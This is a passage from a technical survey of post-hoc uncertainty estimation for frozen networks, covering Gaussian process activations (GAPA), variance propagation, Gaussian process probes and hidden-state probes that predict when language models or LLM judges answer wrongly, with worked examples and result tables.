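2. For each unit, set up a GP whose prior mean is $\phi$ itself, with an RBF kernel.
3. Give the GP the values $\phi(z_1), \dots, \phi(z_N)$ as its observations.
4. For a new input, pass on the GP's posterior mean and variance instead of the plain value $\phi(z_*)$.

The GP formulas at the start assumed a prior mean of zero. With a prior mean function $m$, the posterior mean becomes

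$$\mu_* = m(z_*) + \kappa_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\bigl(y - m(Z)\bigr),$$

where $m(Z)$ is the vector of prior means at the stored points and $\sigma_n^2$ is a tiny noise term for numerical stability. The data can change the prediction only through the residuals $y - m(Z)$. In GAPA both terms are $\phi(Z)$, so every residual is zero and $\mu_* = \phi(z_*)$ at every point, whatever the kernel. The variance formula contains neither $m$ nor $y$, so it stays the same as for a zero-mean GP.

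Suppose a ReLU unit has one stored pre-activation at 2, and the length-scale and signal variance are both 1. At a new pre-activation of 3, a zero-mean GP would predict $2 \times 0.607 = 1.21$. GAPA predicts 3, as ReLU does, with a variance of $1 - 0.607^2 = 0.63$.

The GP's variance is better understood as a score for distance from the stored activations, in the units of a variance. In the GP, it represents uncertainty about the activation function, but that function is known exactly; ReLU, for example, maps 3 to 3. The score can still be useful, because training adjusted the later layers only to activations like the stored ones.

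### What the variance depends on

Bergna and colleagues set the kernel's hyperparameters by simple rules instead of fitting them. The length-scale is the median distance between pairs of training points, estimated from a million random pairs. Each unit's signal standard deviation is the standard deviation of its pre-activations over the training set.

The kernel compares whole pre-activation vectors, and all units in a layer share one length-scale. Apart from the tiny noise term, each unit's variance is therefore its own signal variance times a number between 0 and 1 that is the same for the whole layer. So the only new information each GP layer adds about an input is its distance from the stored vectors.

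The original version, in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2025), gave each unit in the first layer a GP on that unit's own pre-activation. These GPs can detect an unusual value of one unit but not an unusual combination of values. If the stored vectors are $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, the new vector $(1, 1)$ gets almost no variance, because each unit already has a stored value of 1. With a kernel on the whole vector and a length-scale of 1, it gets 46% of the prior variance.

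The stored vectors and kernel settings do not depend on labels. A new image that lies close to stored vectors therefore gets a variance near zero, even if people labelled many similar training images inconsistently. A GP fitted to the labels would have a larger noise variance in that case.

*Fixed-Mean Gaussian Processes for Post-hoc Bayesian Deep Learning* (Ortega, Rodriguez-Santana and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) puts a GP at the network's output and fixes its posterior mean to the network's prediction. A universal kernel, whose weighted sums can approximate any continuous function, makes this possible. Variational inference then fits the variances using the training inputs and labels, with an objective chosen to keep them from shrinking to zero. On a one-dimensional example, the method could model noise that varied with the input.

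### Scaling to large datasets

Exact conditioning would require solving an $N \times N$ system for every unit, so Bergna and colleagues reduce the computation in two stages. Before deployment, they group the stored vectors with k-means clustering and keep only the cluster centres as inducing points. For each new input, they find the 50 nearest centres with a fast search index and condition on those alone, which requires solving a $50 \times 50$ system. Neither stage changes the mean, because $\phi$ can be evaluated at any centre, so the residuals there are again zero.

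They prove that with fixed kernel settings, removing conditioning points can never lower a GP's variance, so using only 50 neighbours errs on the side of more uncertainty. But the proof does not cover the clustering, because a cluster centre need not lie near any training point. Suppose the stored values are 0 and 2 and the length-scale is 1. A GP conditioned on both values has a variance of 0.35 at the midpoint. If k-means replaces them with a single centre at 1, the variance there is almost zero, although there are no data at 1. Too few clusters can therefore hide the gaps that Morales-Álvarez and colleagues wanted to detect.

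The number of inducing points affects performance. On MNIST, with a GP at the fourth layer and inducing points chosen to lie far apart, the NLL fell from 0.248 with 10 points to 0.219 with 5,000 and 0.119 with 40,000. The AUROC for FashionMNIST images rose from 0.897 to 0.953. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so this selection rule needed two-thirds of them, whereas k-means reached its best results with far fewer.

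Increasing the number of neighbours from 1 to 500 lowered the ECE on MNIST from about 0.062 to 0.015 and raised the AUROC from 0.950 to 0.963, but made testing take about eight times as long.

### Carrying the variance to the output

The rest of the network is frozen, so one can compute how it changes the variance instead of drawing samples. At each layer, GAPA keeps a mean and a variance for every unit. In a linear layer $z = Wh + b$, if the entries of $h$ are uncorrelated, the variances add up with squared weights:

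$$v_z = (W \odot W)\, v_h ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry, so $W \odot W$ contains the squared weights.

For a nonlinearity, GAPA replaces the function by its tangent at the mean, an approximation known as the delta method. The mean goes through unchanged, and the variance is multiplied by the squared slope:

$$\mu_y = \phi(\mu_z), \qquad v_y = \phi'(\mu_z)^2 \odot v_z .$$

If a later layer also has GP activations, its input is already uncertain. The layer's variance is then the sum of its own GP variance at the mean input and the variance arriving from below:

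$$v_y = v_{\mathrm{GP}}(\mu_z) + \phi'(\mu_z)^2 \odot v_z .$$

Transformers need rules for two more operations, attention and normalization. Attention mixes the vectors of different tokens using weights computed from the tokens themselves, and GAPA treats these weights as exact. Bergna and colleagues also derived a rule with uncertain weights, but it was slower and let the variances grow quickly with depth. A normalization layer divides a vector by its typical size, so GAPA divides the variance by the expected squared size.

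For a classifier, GAPA produces a mean and a variance $v_c$ for each class score. It divides each mean by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v_c/8}$, as last-layer Laplace does, and applies the softmax to the results.

Here is the full calculation for a tiny network with two ReLU layers of two units each and one output score. The first layer has GP activations with signal variances 1 and 0.25, and the input's pre-activation vector is one length-scale from the only stored vector.

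| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variances from the GP | $1 - e^{-1} = 0.632$, times 1 and 0.25 | 0.632 and 0.158 |
| Linear layer with weights (1, 2) and (0.5, −1) | $0.632 + 4 \times 0.158$ and $0.25 \times 0.632 + 0.158$ | 1.264 and 0.316 |
| ReLU at means 0.5 and −0.3 | slopes 1 and 0 | means 0.5 and 0, variances 1.264 and 0 |
| Output with weights (2, 1) | $2 \times 0.5 + 0$ and $4 \times 1.264 + 0$ | mean 1.0, variance 5.06 |

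The plain network turns a score of 1.0 into a probability of 0.73. Including the output variance reduces the score to 0.58 and the probability to 0.64. If the second layer also had GP activations, with a variance of 0.22 for each unit, the output variance would rise to 6.16 and the probability would fall to 0.63.

### Errors in the propagation

The output mean in this example is 1.0 only because of the tangent approximation. The second unit has a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.56 before the ReLU, so it would be positive about 30% of the time. Passing the Gaussian distributions through the ReLU exactly gives the score a mean of 1.59 and a variance of 2.73. GAPA keeps the network's prediction because it ignores this shift in the mean.

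Keeping the shift may be better. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) studies the same kind of propagation in networks whose uncertainty comes from their weights. It compares the tangent rules with new ones that use exact formulas for the activation functions, a better rule for normalization layers, and a variance scaling factor at key layers, fitted on held-out data. On CIFAR-100 with a vision transformer, the tangent rules lowered the ECE from 4.6% to 3.0%, and the new rules lowered it to 1.9%.

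They also measured what share of images a classifier can answer if it abstains on the uncertain ones to keep its error rate at 1%. The plain network could answer 52.8%, compared with 51.3% using the tangent rules and 56.9% using the new ones. The new rules also raised accuracy from 87.2% to 88.1%, because they change the predictions. These gains suggest that leaving the predictions unchanged gives up some performance, but they may not carry over to GAPA, whose variances come from a different source.

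The other approximation is to ignore correlations between units. Suppose one uncertain unit with variance $v$ feeds two units with weight 1 each, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The uncertainty cancels, so the true variance is 0, but ignoring correlations gives $2v$. If the next layer adds them instead, the true variance is $4v$, and ignoring correlations still gives $2v$. *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (2019) therefore keeps the full covariance matrix after a linear layer. In an experiment in *Tractable Approximate Gaussian Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), a small ReLU network with full covariances propagated input uncertainty correctly to the output, but one with uncorrelated units did not.

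Full covariance matrices are too large for most modern networks. A layer with 3,072 units needs a matrix with 9.4 million entries for every token. Wieczorek and colleagues found that the errors compound with depth, and their scaling factors correct for this on average. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) derives exact formulas for networks with one hidden layer.

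In rare cases, GAPA can also predict a different class from the network. The correction shrinks each class score according to its own variance, so if the two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.8, with variances of 5 and 1, they become 1.16 and 1.53, and their order reverses. The predicted class stays the same only if it is taken from the uncorrected scores. In the reported experiments, GAPA's accuracies match those of the plain networks.

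### Regression results depend on a learned noise model

Both versions of the method were tested on three large regression datasets: flight delays (Airline), release years of songs (Year) and taxi trips (Taxi). One variant in the 2025 paper rescales the output variance with two fitted numbers, and the other learns the GP's variances and kernel settings by minimising the NLL of the training targets. The 2026 version goes back to preset kernels but adds a small network that predicts the noise variance from the hidden representation. This network is trained on the targets while the mean stays fixed. The table gives the NLL.

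| Model | Airline | Year | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network (2025) | 5.087 | 3.674 | 3.763 |
| Preset GP, two fitted numbers (2025) | 5.083 | 3.644 | 3.668 |
| GP variances learned from targets (2025) | 5.067 | 3.545 | 3.268 |
| Plain network (2026) | 5.121 | 3.673 | 3.775 |
| Preset GP plus noise network (2026) | 4.946 | 3.470 | 3.112 |
| VaLLA (2026) | 4.965 | 3.485 | 3.232 |

VaLLA, the strongest competitor, approximates the GP of the linearised network with inducing points (200 of them here).

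The 2026 version has the best NLL on all three datasets, but the GP activations may contribute little to this. With a preset GP and only two fitted numbers, NLL improved on the plain network's by 0.004, 0.030 and 0.095. The larger gains of 0.175, 0.203 and 0.663 appeared only with the noise network. The plain networks differ slightly between the papers, and neither paper reports results for the noise network without the GP. Still, this pattern fits Jordahn and colleagues' finding that much of the useful information about regression errors lies in how the noise varies with the input.

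GAPA's result on Taxi is less favourable under the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which generalises the mean absolute error to predicted distributions. Lower is better. GAPA had the best CRPS on Airline (18.07) and Year (4.66), but on Taxi it had 4.04, compared with 3.76 for the plain network and 3.38 for an ensemble. GAPA and the plain network predict identical means, so the difference between them comes from the variances. One possible reason is that NLL penalises a few very large errors much more than CRPS does, so a model trained on NLL widens its error bars to cover them.

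### Image classifiers

Bergna and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units on MNIST and FashionMNIST, treating each dataset as the OOD data for the other. The AUROCs in the table use the entropy of the predicted probabilities as the uncertainty score, and the test time is for MNIST.

| Method | ECE, MNIST | AUROC, MNIST | ECE, FashionMNIST | AUROC, FashionMNIST | Test time (seconds) |
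|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.005 | 0.919 | 0.007 | 0.846 | 1.2 |
| Laplace, all layers | 0.042 | 0.971 | 0.020 | 0.909 | 2.9 |
| Ensemble | 0.038 | 0.936 | 0.041 | 0.863 | 11.9 |
| GAPA, uncorrelated units | 0.016 | 0.963 | 0.009 | 0.941 | 2.1 |
| GAPA, full covariance | 0.013 | 0.969 | 0.009 | 0.990 | 8.9 |

GAPA improves OOD detection on both datasets but makes calibration worse. On MNIST, its ECE is about three times that of the plain network, which was already well calibrated. GAPA's preset variances probably lower its confidence on familiar digits too, which would explain why the ECE improved when more neighbours made the variances smaller. An appendix table that should report the same MNIST experiment gives an ECE of 0.049 instead of 0.016 and an NLL of 0.109 instead of 0.073, so it is uncertain how much GAPA worsens calibration.

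The full covariance helps most on FashionMNIST, where it raises the AUROC from 0.941 to 0.990, but it takes four times as long to run.

The same paper reports a score that isolates the epistemic part of the uncertainty, defined as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two plausible predictions for a two-class problem are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the score is $0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368$. If both are (0.5, 0.5), the score is zero, because the predictions are identical and the uncertainty comes only from the ambiguity of the input. By this score, GAPA with uncorrelated units had AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.993, the best of any method apart from its full-covariance version, compared with 0.919 and 0.983 for the density method DDU.

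The GP's position in the network changes the balance between calibration and detection. The results below are for a network with four possible GP positions and 55,000 inducing points. The AUROC is again based on entropy.

| GP position | NLL, MNIST | AUROC, MNIST | NLL, FashionMNIST | AUROC, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.072 | 0.915 | 0.326 | 0.870 |
| Layer 3 | 0.068 | 0.933 | 0.309 | 0.901 |
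| Layer 4 | 0.117 | 0.951 | 0.353 | 0.973 |
| All four | 0.142 | 0.953 | 0.384 | 0.974 |

The last position detects OOD images best but has a clearly worse NLL than the third. Using all four positions worsens the NLL further and barely improves detection.

Postels and colleagues found the reverse for densities on a network trained on digits, where the first layer detected FashionMNIST best. The two experiments differ in more than the score, but one likely reason for the opposite results is that GAPA's variance has to pass through the rest of the network to reach the output. A tanh unit with a mean pre-activation of 2 has a slope of 0.07, so it passes on only 0.5% of its input variance. An early layer may therefore detect an unfamiliar image but have little effect on the output.

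Bergna and colleagues applied GAPA to pretrained residual networks of four depths on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as the OOD data. Results for the smallest and largest networks follow.

| Method | NLL, ResNet-20 | AUROC, ResNet-20 | NLL, ResNet-56 | AUROC, ResNet-56 | Test time, ResNet-56 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.282 | 0.876 | 0.252 | 0.924 | 0.9 |
| Variational inference on the weights | 0.231 | 0.865 | 0.188 | 0.929 | 1.2 |
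| SNGP | 0.266 | 0.875 | 0.229 | 0.940 | 3.0 |
| VaLLA | 0.231 | 0.940 | 0.188 | 0.960 | 364 |
| GAPA | 0.258 | 0.907 | 0.230 | 0.953 | 3.3 |

VaLLA detects the house numbers best here but takes about a hundred times as long as GAPA. On ResNet-44, GAPA was slightly ahead, with an AUROC of 0.931 against 0.928. GAPA is therefore a good choice if OOD detection has to be fast, but a weaker one if the probabilities matter most, since variational inference on the weights had a better NLL and ran in about a third of the time.

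GAPA can also produce uncertainty maps for images. Bergna and colleagues tested this with a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel, trained to outline pets in photographs. They applied GAPA to the 64-number summary vector at the centre of the network. In three example images, the uncertain regions were mostly where the network had mislabelled pixels. They report no score over a whole test set for this task.

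### A language model

The largest test used LLaMA-3.2-3B, a language model with 3,072 units per hidden vector. Bergna and colleagues stored about 12 million pre-activation vectors while the model read WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and compressed them with k-means. They then tested how well the epistemic score, averaged over each passage, could tell new WikiText passages from passages of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. To compute the epistemic score, they drew 512 sets of scores for the 512 most likely next tokens at each position, which needs no further runs of the model.

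The baseline was the entropy of the plain model's predictions after dividing all its scores by one temperature, chosen on the test data itself to give the best result any single temperature could. GAPA at layer 27 beat this baseline once it had more than about 1,000 inducing points, and conditioning on 50 neighbours worked better than using fewer. Last-layer Laplace did no better than chance because its estimate of the curvature was close to zero.

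With 100,000 inducing points, detection also varied by layer, generally improving in later layers but dropping noticeably in the middle of the network.

The test shows that the score can detect text unlike the stored text, but not that LLaMA has learned less about web pages than about Wikipedia. Bergna and colleagues note that OpenWebText is most likely unfamiliar only to the GP, not to LLaMA. If they had stored activations from OpenWebText instead, the score would probably have marked the Wikipedia passages as unfamiliar, with no change in the model. For a model whose training data are secret, the choice of reference text therefore partly determines what counts as uncertain.

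The experiment also leaves out a simpler baseline, the distance from a passage's activations to their nearest stored neighbours. GAPA's variance at a single layer is a function of such distances, so including this baseline would show whether converting them into variances and carrying those to the output improves on using the distances directly.

The main practical limitation is memory. At four bytes per number, 100,000 inducing points take 1.2 GB for each layer that has a GP. Without the compression, the 12 million vectors would take about 147 GB.

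## Reading uncertainty from frozen language, vision and robot models

GAPA measures how far a network's activations lie from a stored set, regardless of what they represent. Probing tests whether activations represent a particular concept. To test an image model for the concept "dog", a researcher runs labelled pictures through the frozen model, records one layer's activations, and trains a small classifier, usually linear, to predict the label from them. If the classifier is accurate on new pictures, the layer contains the information in a form that such a classifier can use.

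A plain probe outputs one probability, with no measure of how reliable it is. A probability of 0.5 for a picture may mean that people label such pictures inconsistently, or that the probe's training data contained nothing like it. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with olives. About 60% of people call an olive a fruit, because the concept is fuzzy. Someone who has been shown one olive, in a martini glass, and told it is a "blicket" may also be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is a blicket, in this case because they have seen only one example.

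### Gaussian process probes

A Gaussian process probe replaces the single classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers. It needs the activations $a$ of a frozen model and a few examples with labels 0 or 1, and it works as follows:

1. Choose a prior for $g(a)$, the probability of a positive label at activation $a$. Wang and colleagues use a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act like counts of positive and negative examples, and set both to the same number $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ below 1 the prior expects a sharp concept, with $g$ close to 0 or 1. With $\epsilon = 1$ every value of $g$ is equally likely.
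2. Turn the Beta distribution into two GPs. A Beta variable equals $t_\alpha/(t_\alpha + t_\beta)$ for two independent Gamma variables. The logarithms of these variables, $f_\alpha$ and $f_\beta$, are approximately Gaussian with mean $\log \epsilon - v/2$ and variance $v = \log(1 + 1/\epsilon)$. The classifier is then $g = 1/(1 + e^{-f})$ with $f = f_\alpha - f_\beta$.
3. Give both GPs a cosine kernel, which compares the directions of two activation vectors after appending a constant 1 to each:

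$$\kappa(a, a') = v\, \frac{a^\top a' + 1}{\sqrt{\lVert a\rVert^2 + 1}\,\sqrt{\lVert a'\rVert^2 + 1}} .$$

4. Condition on the labelled examples. A positive example at $a_i$ changes the Beta parameters there from $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$ to $(\epsilon + s, \epsilon)$, where $s$ sets how much one example counts. For the GPs, this means observing $f_\alpha(a_i) = \log(\epsilon + s) - v'/2$ with noise variance $v' = \log(1 + 1/(\epsilon + s))$, and $f_\beta(a_i)$ at its prior mean with noise variance $v$. A negative example swaps the two roles. The usual GP formulas then give the posterior without any gradient training.
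5. Compute three numbers for a new input. The judged probability is the mean of $g$. The epistemic score, which Wang and colleagues call episteme, is the negative entropy of the distribution of $g$, so it is high if the probe has settled on a narrow range of probabilities. The aleatoric score, alea, is the average entropy of the label given $g$, and its maximum is 0.69.

The table shows this for a new input that has the same activation as the labelled examples, using the experiments' settings ($\epsilon = 0.1$ and $s = 5$).

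| Labelled examples | Judged probability | Variance of $f$ | Episteme | Alea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 4.80 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| One positive | 0.98 | 1.37 | 3.15 | 0.08 |
| One positive, one negative | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The judged probability is the same with no examples as with two contradictory ones, but the other columns differ. However, episteme falls from 3.15 to 0.63 when the contradictory example is added, even though the probe then has more data, because a distribution of $g$ concentrated near 1 has a much lower entropy than one spread around 0.5. The variance of $f$ is a better measure of missing evidence, because another example can only lower it. Wang and colleagues used this variance for OOD detection, mainly to save computation, and found that the choice of prior affected it little.

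The cosine kernel also gives two long activation vectors that point the same way a similarity close to 1, even if they are far apart. The probe therefore treats an unusually large activation as familiar if its direction is familiar.

Most of the experiments used 3D Shapes, a dataset of computer-generated images with six independent factors, such as object colour and shape. Wang and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on different labels and probed their activations. The GP probe was about as accurate as a linear probe and needed as few as 10 examples to recognise colours. A network trained only to classify shape and size also represented colour well, probably because colour is the only cue that separates the object from its background.

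The aleatoric score was tested on data in which a share of the positive labels had been flipped at random, so that the true probability of a positive label was 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The baseline was an ensemble of 100 linear probes, each trained on a random resample of the examples. The GP probe's estimated probabilities correlated better with the true ones at every number of examples. When the true probability was 0.5, the ensemble gave extreme probabilities with eight or more examples, while the GP probe's predictions gathered around 0.5 as its episteme rose.

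The OOD detection experiments also used ResNet-50 and the image-text model CoCa, with ten two-class tasks built from ImageNet. The GP probe did about as well as the best baseline on each task, and the baselines included the Mahalanobis distance. But all the OOD images were random noise, which is easy to detect.

This early work was on binary concepts, mostly in small image models. Later research on language models has instead concentrated on predicting whether the model's own answer is right, mostly with simpler probes.

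### Regressions from layer to layer

The standard baseline for a language model's confidence is the maximum softmax probability, the probability the model assigns to the token it chooses. In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) ask whether Bayesian linear regression can improve on it. They start from interpretability findings which suggest that many layers are mostly inactive when a model hallucinates, which would make each layer's hidden states easier to predict from those of the layer before.

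Their Bayesian Linear Lens uses the hidden state at the answer token in every layer, or its average with the states of the question's tokens. The model answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and each answer gets the label correct or incorrect. For each unit of each layer, they fit two Bayesian linear regressions that predict how much the unit changes from one layer to the next, given the previous layer's activations reduced to their main directions. One regression uses only questions that the model answered correctly, and the other only those it got wrong. On a new question, each unit contributes a log-likelihood ratio

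$$\log \frac{p(\text{change} \mid \text{previous layer, correct})}{p(\text{change} \mid \text{previous layer, incorrect})} .$$

Suppose the regressions predict changes of 0.5 and 1.5 for a unit, both with variance 1, and the observed change is 0.6. The log ratio is $(0.9^2 - 0.1^2)/2 = 0.40$, which is weak evidence that the answer is correct. A sparse logistic regression then combines the 100 most informative ratios, and another adds the maximum probability.

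The regressions used 99,842 training questions. Dakhmouche and colleagues fitted and evaluated the final classifiers by cross-validation on MMLU's test set of about 14,000 questions. The table gives AUROCs for separating correct from incorrect answers. Every method except the first also takes the maximum probability as an input.

| Model | Maximum probability | Raw hidden states | One Gaussian per unit | Layer-to-layer regressions |
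|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.795 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.773 | 0.770 |

The gain is large for Qwen3 and small elsewhere, and it comes from the hidden states rather than the Bayesian regressions. A sparse classifier on the raw hidden states is practically as good, and so is a model without any regression that gives each unit one Gaussian for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. Ordinary regressions also matched the Bayesian ones, as expected with tens of thousands of examples and few inputs, because the posterior over the weights is then very narrow.

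On Qwen3, the maximum-probability baseline was better calibrated than the regressions after both received a monotone correction fitted to labelled data. The correction reduced the baseline's ECE from 0.258 to 0.013, compared with 0.023 for the corrected regressions. It leaves the ranking of the answers essentially unchanged, so the baseline's AUROC stays at about 0.65.

Dakhmouche and colleagues also tested free-form questions from TriviaQA. The model answered each question and then judged its own answer. A sparse probe on the activations from this process had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 across the four models, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the probe was trained on labelled answers, while semantic entropy does not use labels.

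### The path of the hidden state

A final hidden state doesn't show how the network computed it, so *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation layer by layer. Each transformer layer adds vectors to a running total called the residual stream. One of these vectors comes from the layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. At the last token of the prompt, the method records the MLP's vector $m_\ell$ in every layer $\ell$ and the running sum of these vectors, $s_\ell = m_1 + \dots + m_\ell$.

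They compute eleven features per layer, two of which are numerically identical. The features include the size of an update relative to the average, the cosine between successive updates, the cosine between the running sum and its final value, and coherence, which is the length of the running sum divided by the length of the path so far. For example, the updates $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ give a path of length 2 and a sum of length 1.41, so the coherence is 0.71. It would be 1 if both updates pointed the same way and 0 if they cancelled out.

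A sparse logistic regression uses these features to predict whether the model's answer is wrong. It also receives each feature multiplied by the maximum probability, so it can give a sharp turn more weight when the model is confident.

This study's score is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. One sorts the answers by confidence, computes the error rate for the most confident answer, the top two, the top three and so on, and averages these rates. If the outcomes in order of confidence are right, right, wrong and right, the rates are 0, 0, 0.33 and 0.25, and the AURC is 0.15.

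Eusebi and colleagues tested nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on five datasets of 10,000 four-option questions each. The probe beat the maximum probability on 41 of the 45 model–dataset pairs and was worse by at most 0.002 on the other four. The gains were largest where the maximum probability did worst. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, the AURC fell from 0.505 to 0.287, while for Qwen2.5-72B it fell only from 0.073 to 0.053. When the probe used the path features without the maximum probability, it still did better on 35 pairs.

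Comparing the path probe with a larger neural probe on the raw hidden states of all layers shows how much the path features leave out. The path probe matched or beat the larger probe on 24 pairs, came within 0.02 on another six, and was clearly worse on the rest. For Llama-3.1-8B on HaluSum, a set of questions about document summaries, the AURC was 0.211 for the path features and 0.130 for the raw states.

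Despite the paper's title, these results concern ranking and not calibration, because AURC, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores.

The advantage of the path features is that one can inspect the fitted weights. On HaluSum, Qwen2.5-14B's errors were associated with unusually large updates in the last quarter of the network. On CosmosQA, a reading test, they were associated with middle-layer updates perpendicular to the final direction. The pattern therefore depends on the task, and Eusebi and colleagues fit a separate probe for every model and dataset. In preliminary tests on a dataset left out of training, the probe beat the maximum probability only in some cases.

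### Calibrated confidence for language-model judges

Developers often use language models as judges that pick the better of two responses. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, designed a probe for such judges with calibration as the goal. The judge reasons, expresses its uncertainty in words and then gives a verdict. The probe, a linear model, predicts whether the verdict is correct from the residual stream at the last token, and it worked best on the middle layers.

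The training loss is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Predicting the true probability minimises this loss on average. If a kind of verdict is right 70% of the time, always predicting 0.7 gives an average loss of $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$, while always predicting 1 gives 0.30.

The probe was trained on about 23,000 comparisons from the PPE benchmark, which has separate parts on correctness and human preferences. The table compares the ECE of three methods for two judges on held-out PPE data and on two benchmarks not used to train the probe. "Stated" is the confidence the judge gives in words, and "Samples" is the share of ten sampled verdicts that agree with the majority.

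| Benchmark | Llama 70B: stated | Samples | Probe | Qwen 32B: stated | Samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| PPE, preferences | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench (unseen) | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench (unseen) | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

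The probe needs about a tenth of the computation of the sampling method. It is clearly better calibrated on three of the four benchmarks for Llama 70B and on two for Qwen 32B, but worse on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probe's conservative confidence estimates. RewardBench is easier, so a judge's consistently high confidence happens to match its accuracy there. The probe was trained on harder comparisons, where verdicts were wrong more often, which probably made its confidence too low on RewardBench.

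Despite its low ECE, the probe had limited ability to tell wrong verdicts from correct ones. On JudgeBench its AUROC was 0.58 for Llama 70B, 0.52 (almost chance) for Llama 8B, and 0.71 for Qwen 32B, where the judge's stated confidence did nearly as well at 0.69. Such a probe is only modestly useful for deciding which doubtful verdicts to send to a human reviewer.

### Where uncertainty can be observed

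All of these probes assume that the hidden states contain information about errors that the output lacks. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, tested how much. They distinguish four kinds of quantity in a transformer from which a method can estimate uncertainty:

- the separate updates that attention heads and feed-forward networks add to the residual stream
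- the hidden state, which is the sum of these updates
- the token probabilities, which the model computes from the hidden state
- the distribution over meanings, which one gets by grouping differently worded answers that mean the same.

Each quantity is computed from the one before it, and each step loses information. Summing the updates removes the record of what each component contributed. Normalization removes the length of the hidden state, so a state and its double give the same token probabilities. Grouping by meaning removes the difference between "10 cents" and "$0.10". As with successive layers, a later quantity cannot restore information lost earlier, but it may be easier for a probe to use.

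To measure usable information, Liang and colleagues trained probes to predict whether an answer was correct. The first probe used features of the meanings of 20 sampled answers, and each later probe added features of the next quantity inward. TriviaQA and PopQA are sets of open-ended factual questions. The table gives AUROCs.

| Features | TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | PopQA, Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | PopQA, Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B |
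|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 | 0.882 | 0.893 | 0.768 |
| + token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.773 |
| + hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.774 |
| + separate updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 | 0.900 | 0.913 | 0.775 |

Hidden states add a small but real gain, which is largest for the instruction-tuned Qwen model on open-ended questions and close to zero on MMLU, where an answer is a single letter. The separate updates add almost nothing. Hidden states help most on errors the model makes with high confidence, the ones that output probabilities are worst at revealing.

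The large gain on Qwen3 in Dakhmouche and colleagues' table does not necessarily contradict this, because their baseline uses only a single probability from the output distribution. Liang and colleagues give their probes richer features of the output and 20 sampled answers.

Liang and colleagues also split the last token's hidden state into directions that strongly affect the token scores and directions that hardly affect them. A probe on the weak directions alone predicted correctness well, but adding them to the strong directions brought almost no improvement. The weak directions therefore mostly repeat information about errors that the strong directions already contain.

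Established estimators recovered less information about uncertainty than the probes did. For example, INSIDE, which measures how much hidden states vary across sampled answers, performed no better than chance on MMLU because the samples produced nearly identical states.

### Probes transfer poorly between tasks

Training a probe requires labelled answers, so a probe is most useful if it also works on questions unlike those it was trained on. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, tested this with two language models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. Their probe was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Its input was the 4,096 values of a middle layer at the last token of the answer. It was trained to predict whether the answer was correct or, for short free-form answers, how closely its wording matched the reference.

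The six datasets cover factual knowledge (MMLU, TriviaQA), reading comprehension (RACE, SQuAD) and commonsense reasoning (SWAG, Winogrande). The table shows AUROCs for Llama2-7B, with the proposed repair added in the last column.

| Trained on | Tested on | Probe trained on the test dataset | Hidden state only | With output features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | TriviaQA | 0.796 | 0.669 | 0.782 |
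| Winogrande | TriviaQA | 0.796 | 0.565 | 0.634 |
| TriviaQA | SQuAD | 0.798 | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| TriviaQA | Winogrande | 0.777 | 0.549 | 0.587 |
| RACE | MMLU | 0.718 | 0.663 | 0.681 |
| SWAG | MMLU | 0.718 | 0.547 | 0.522 |
| RACE | SWAG | 0.776 | 0.534 | 0.514 |

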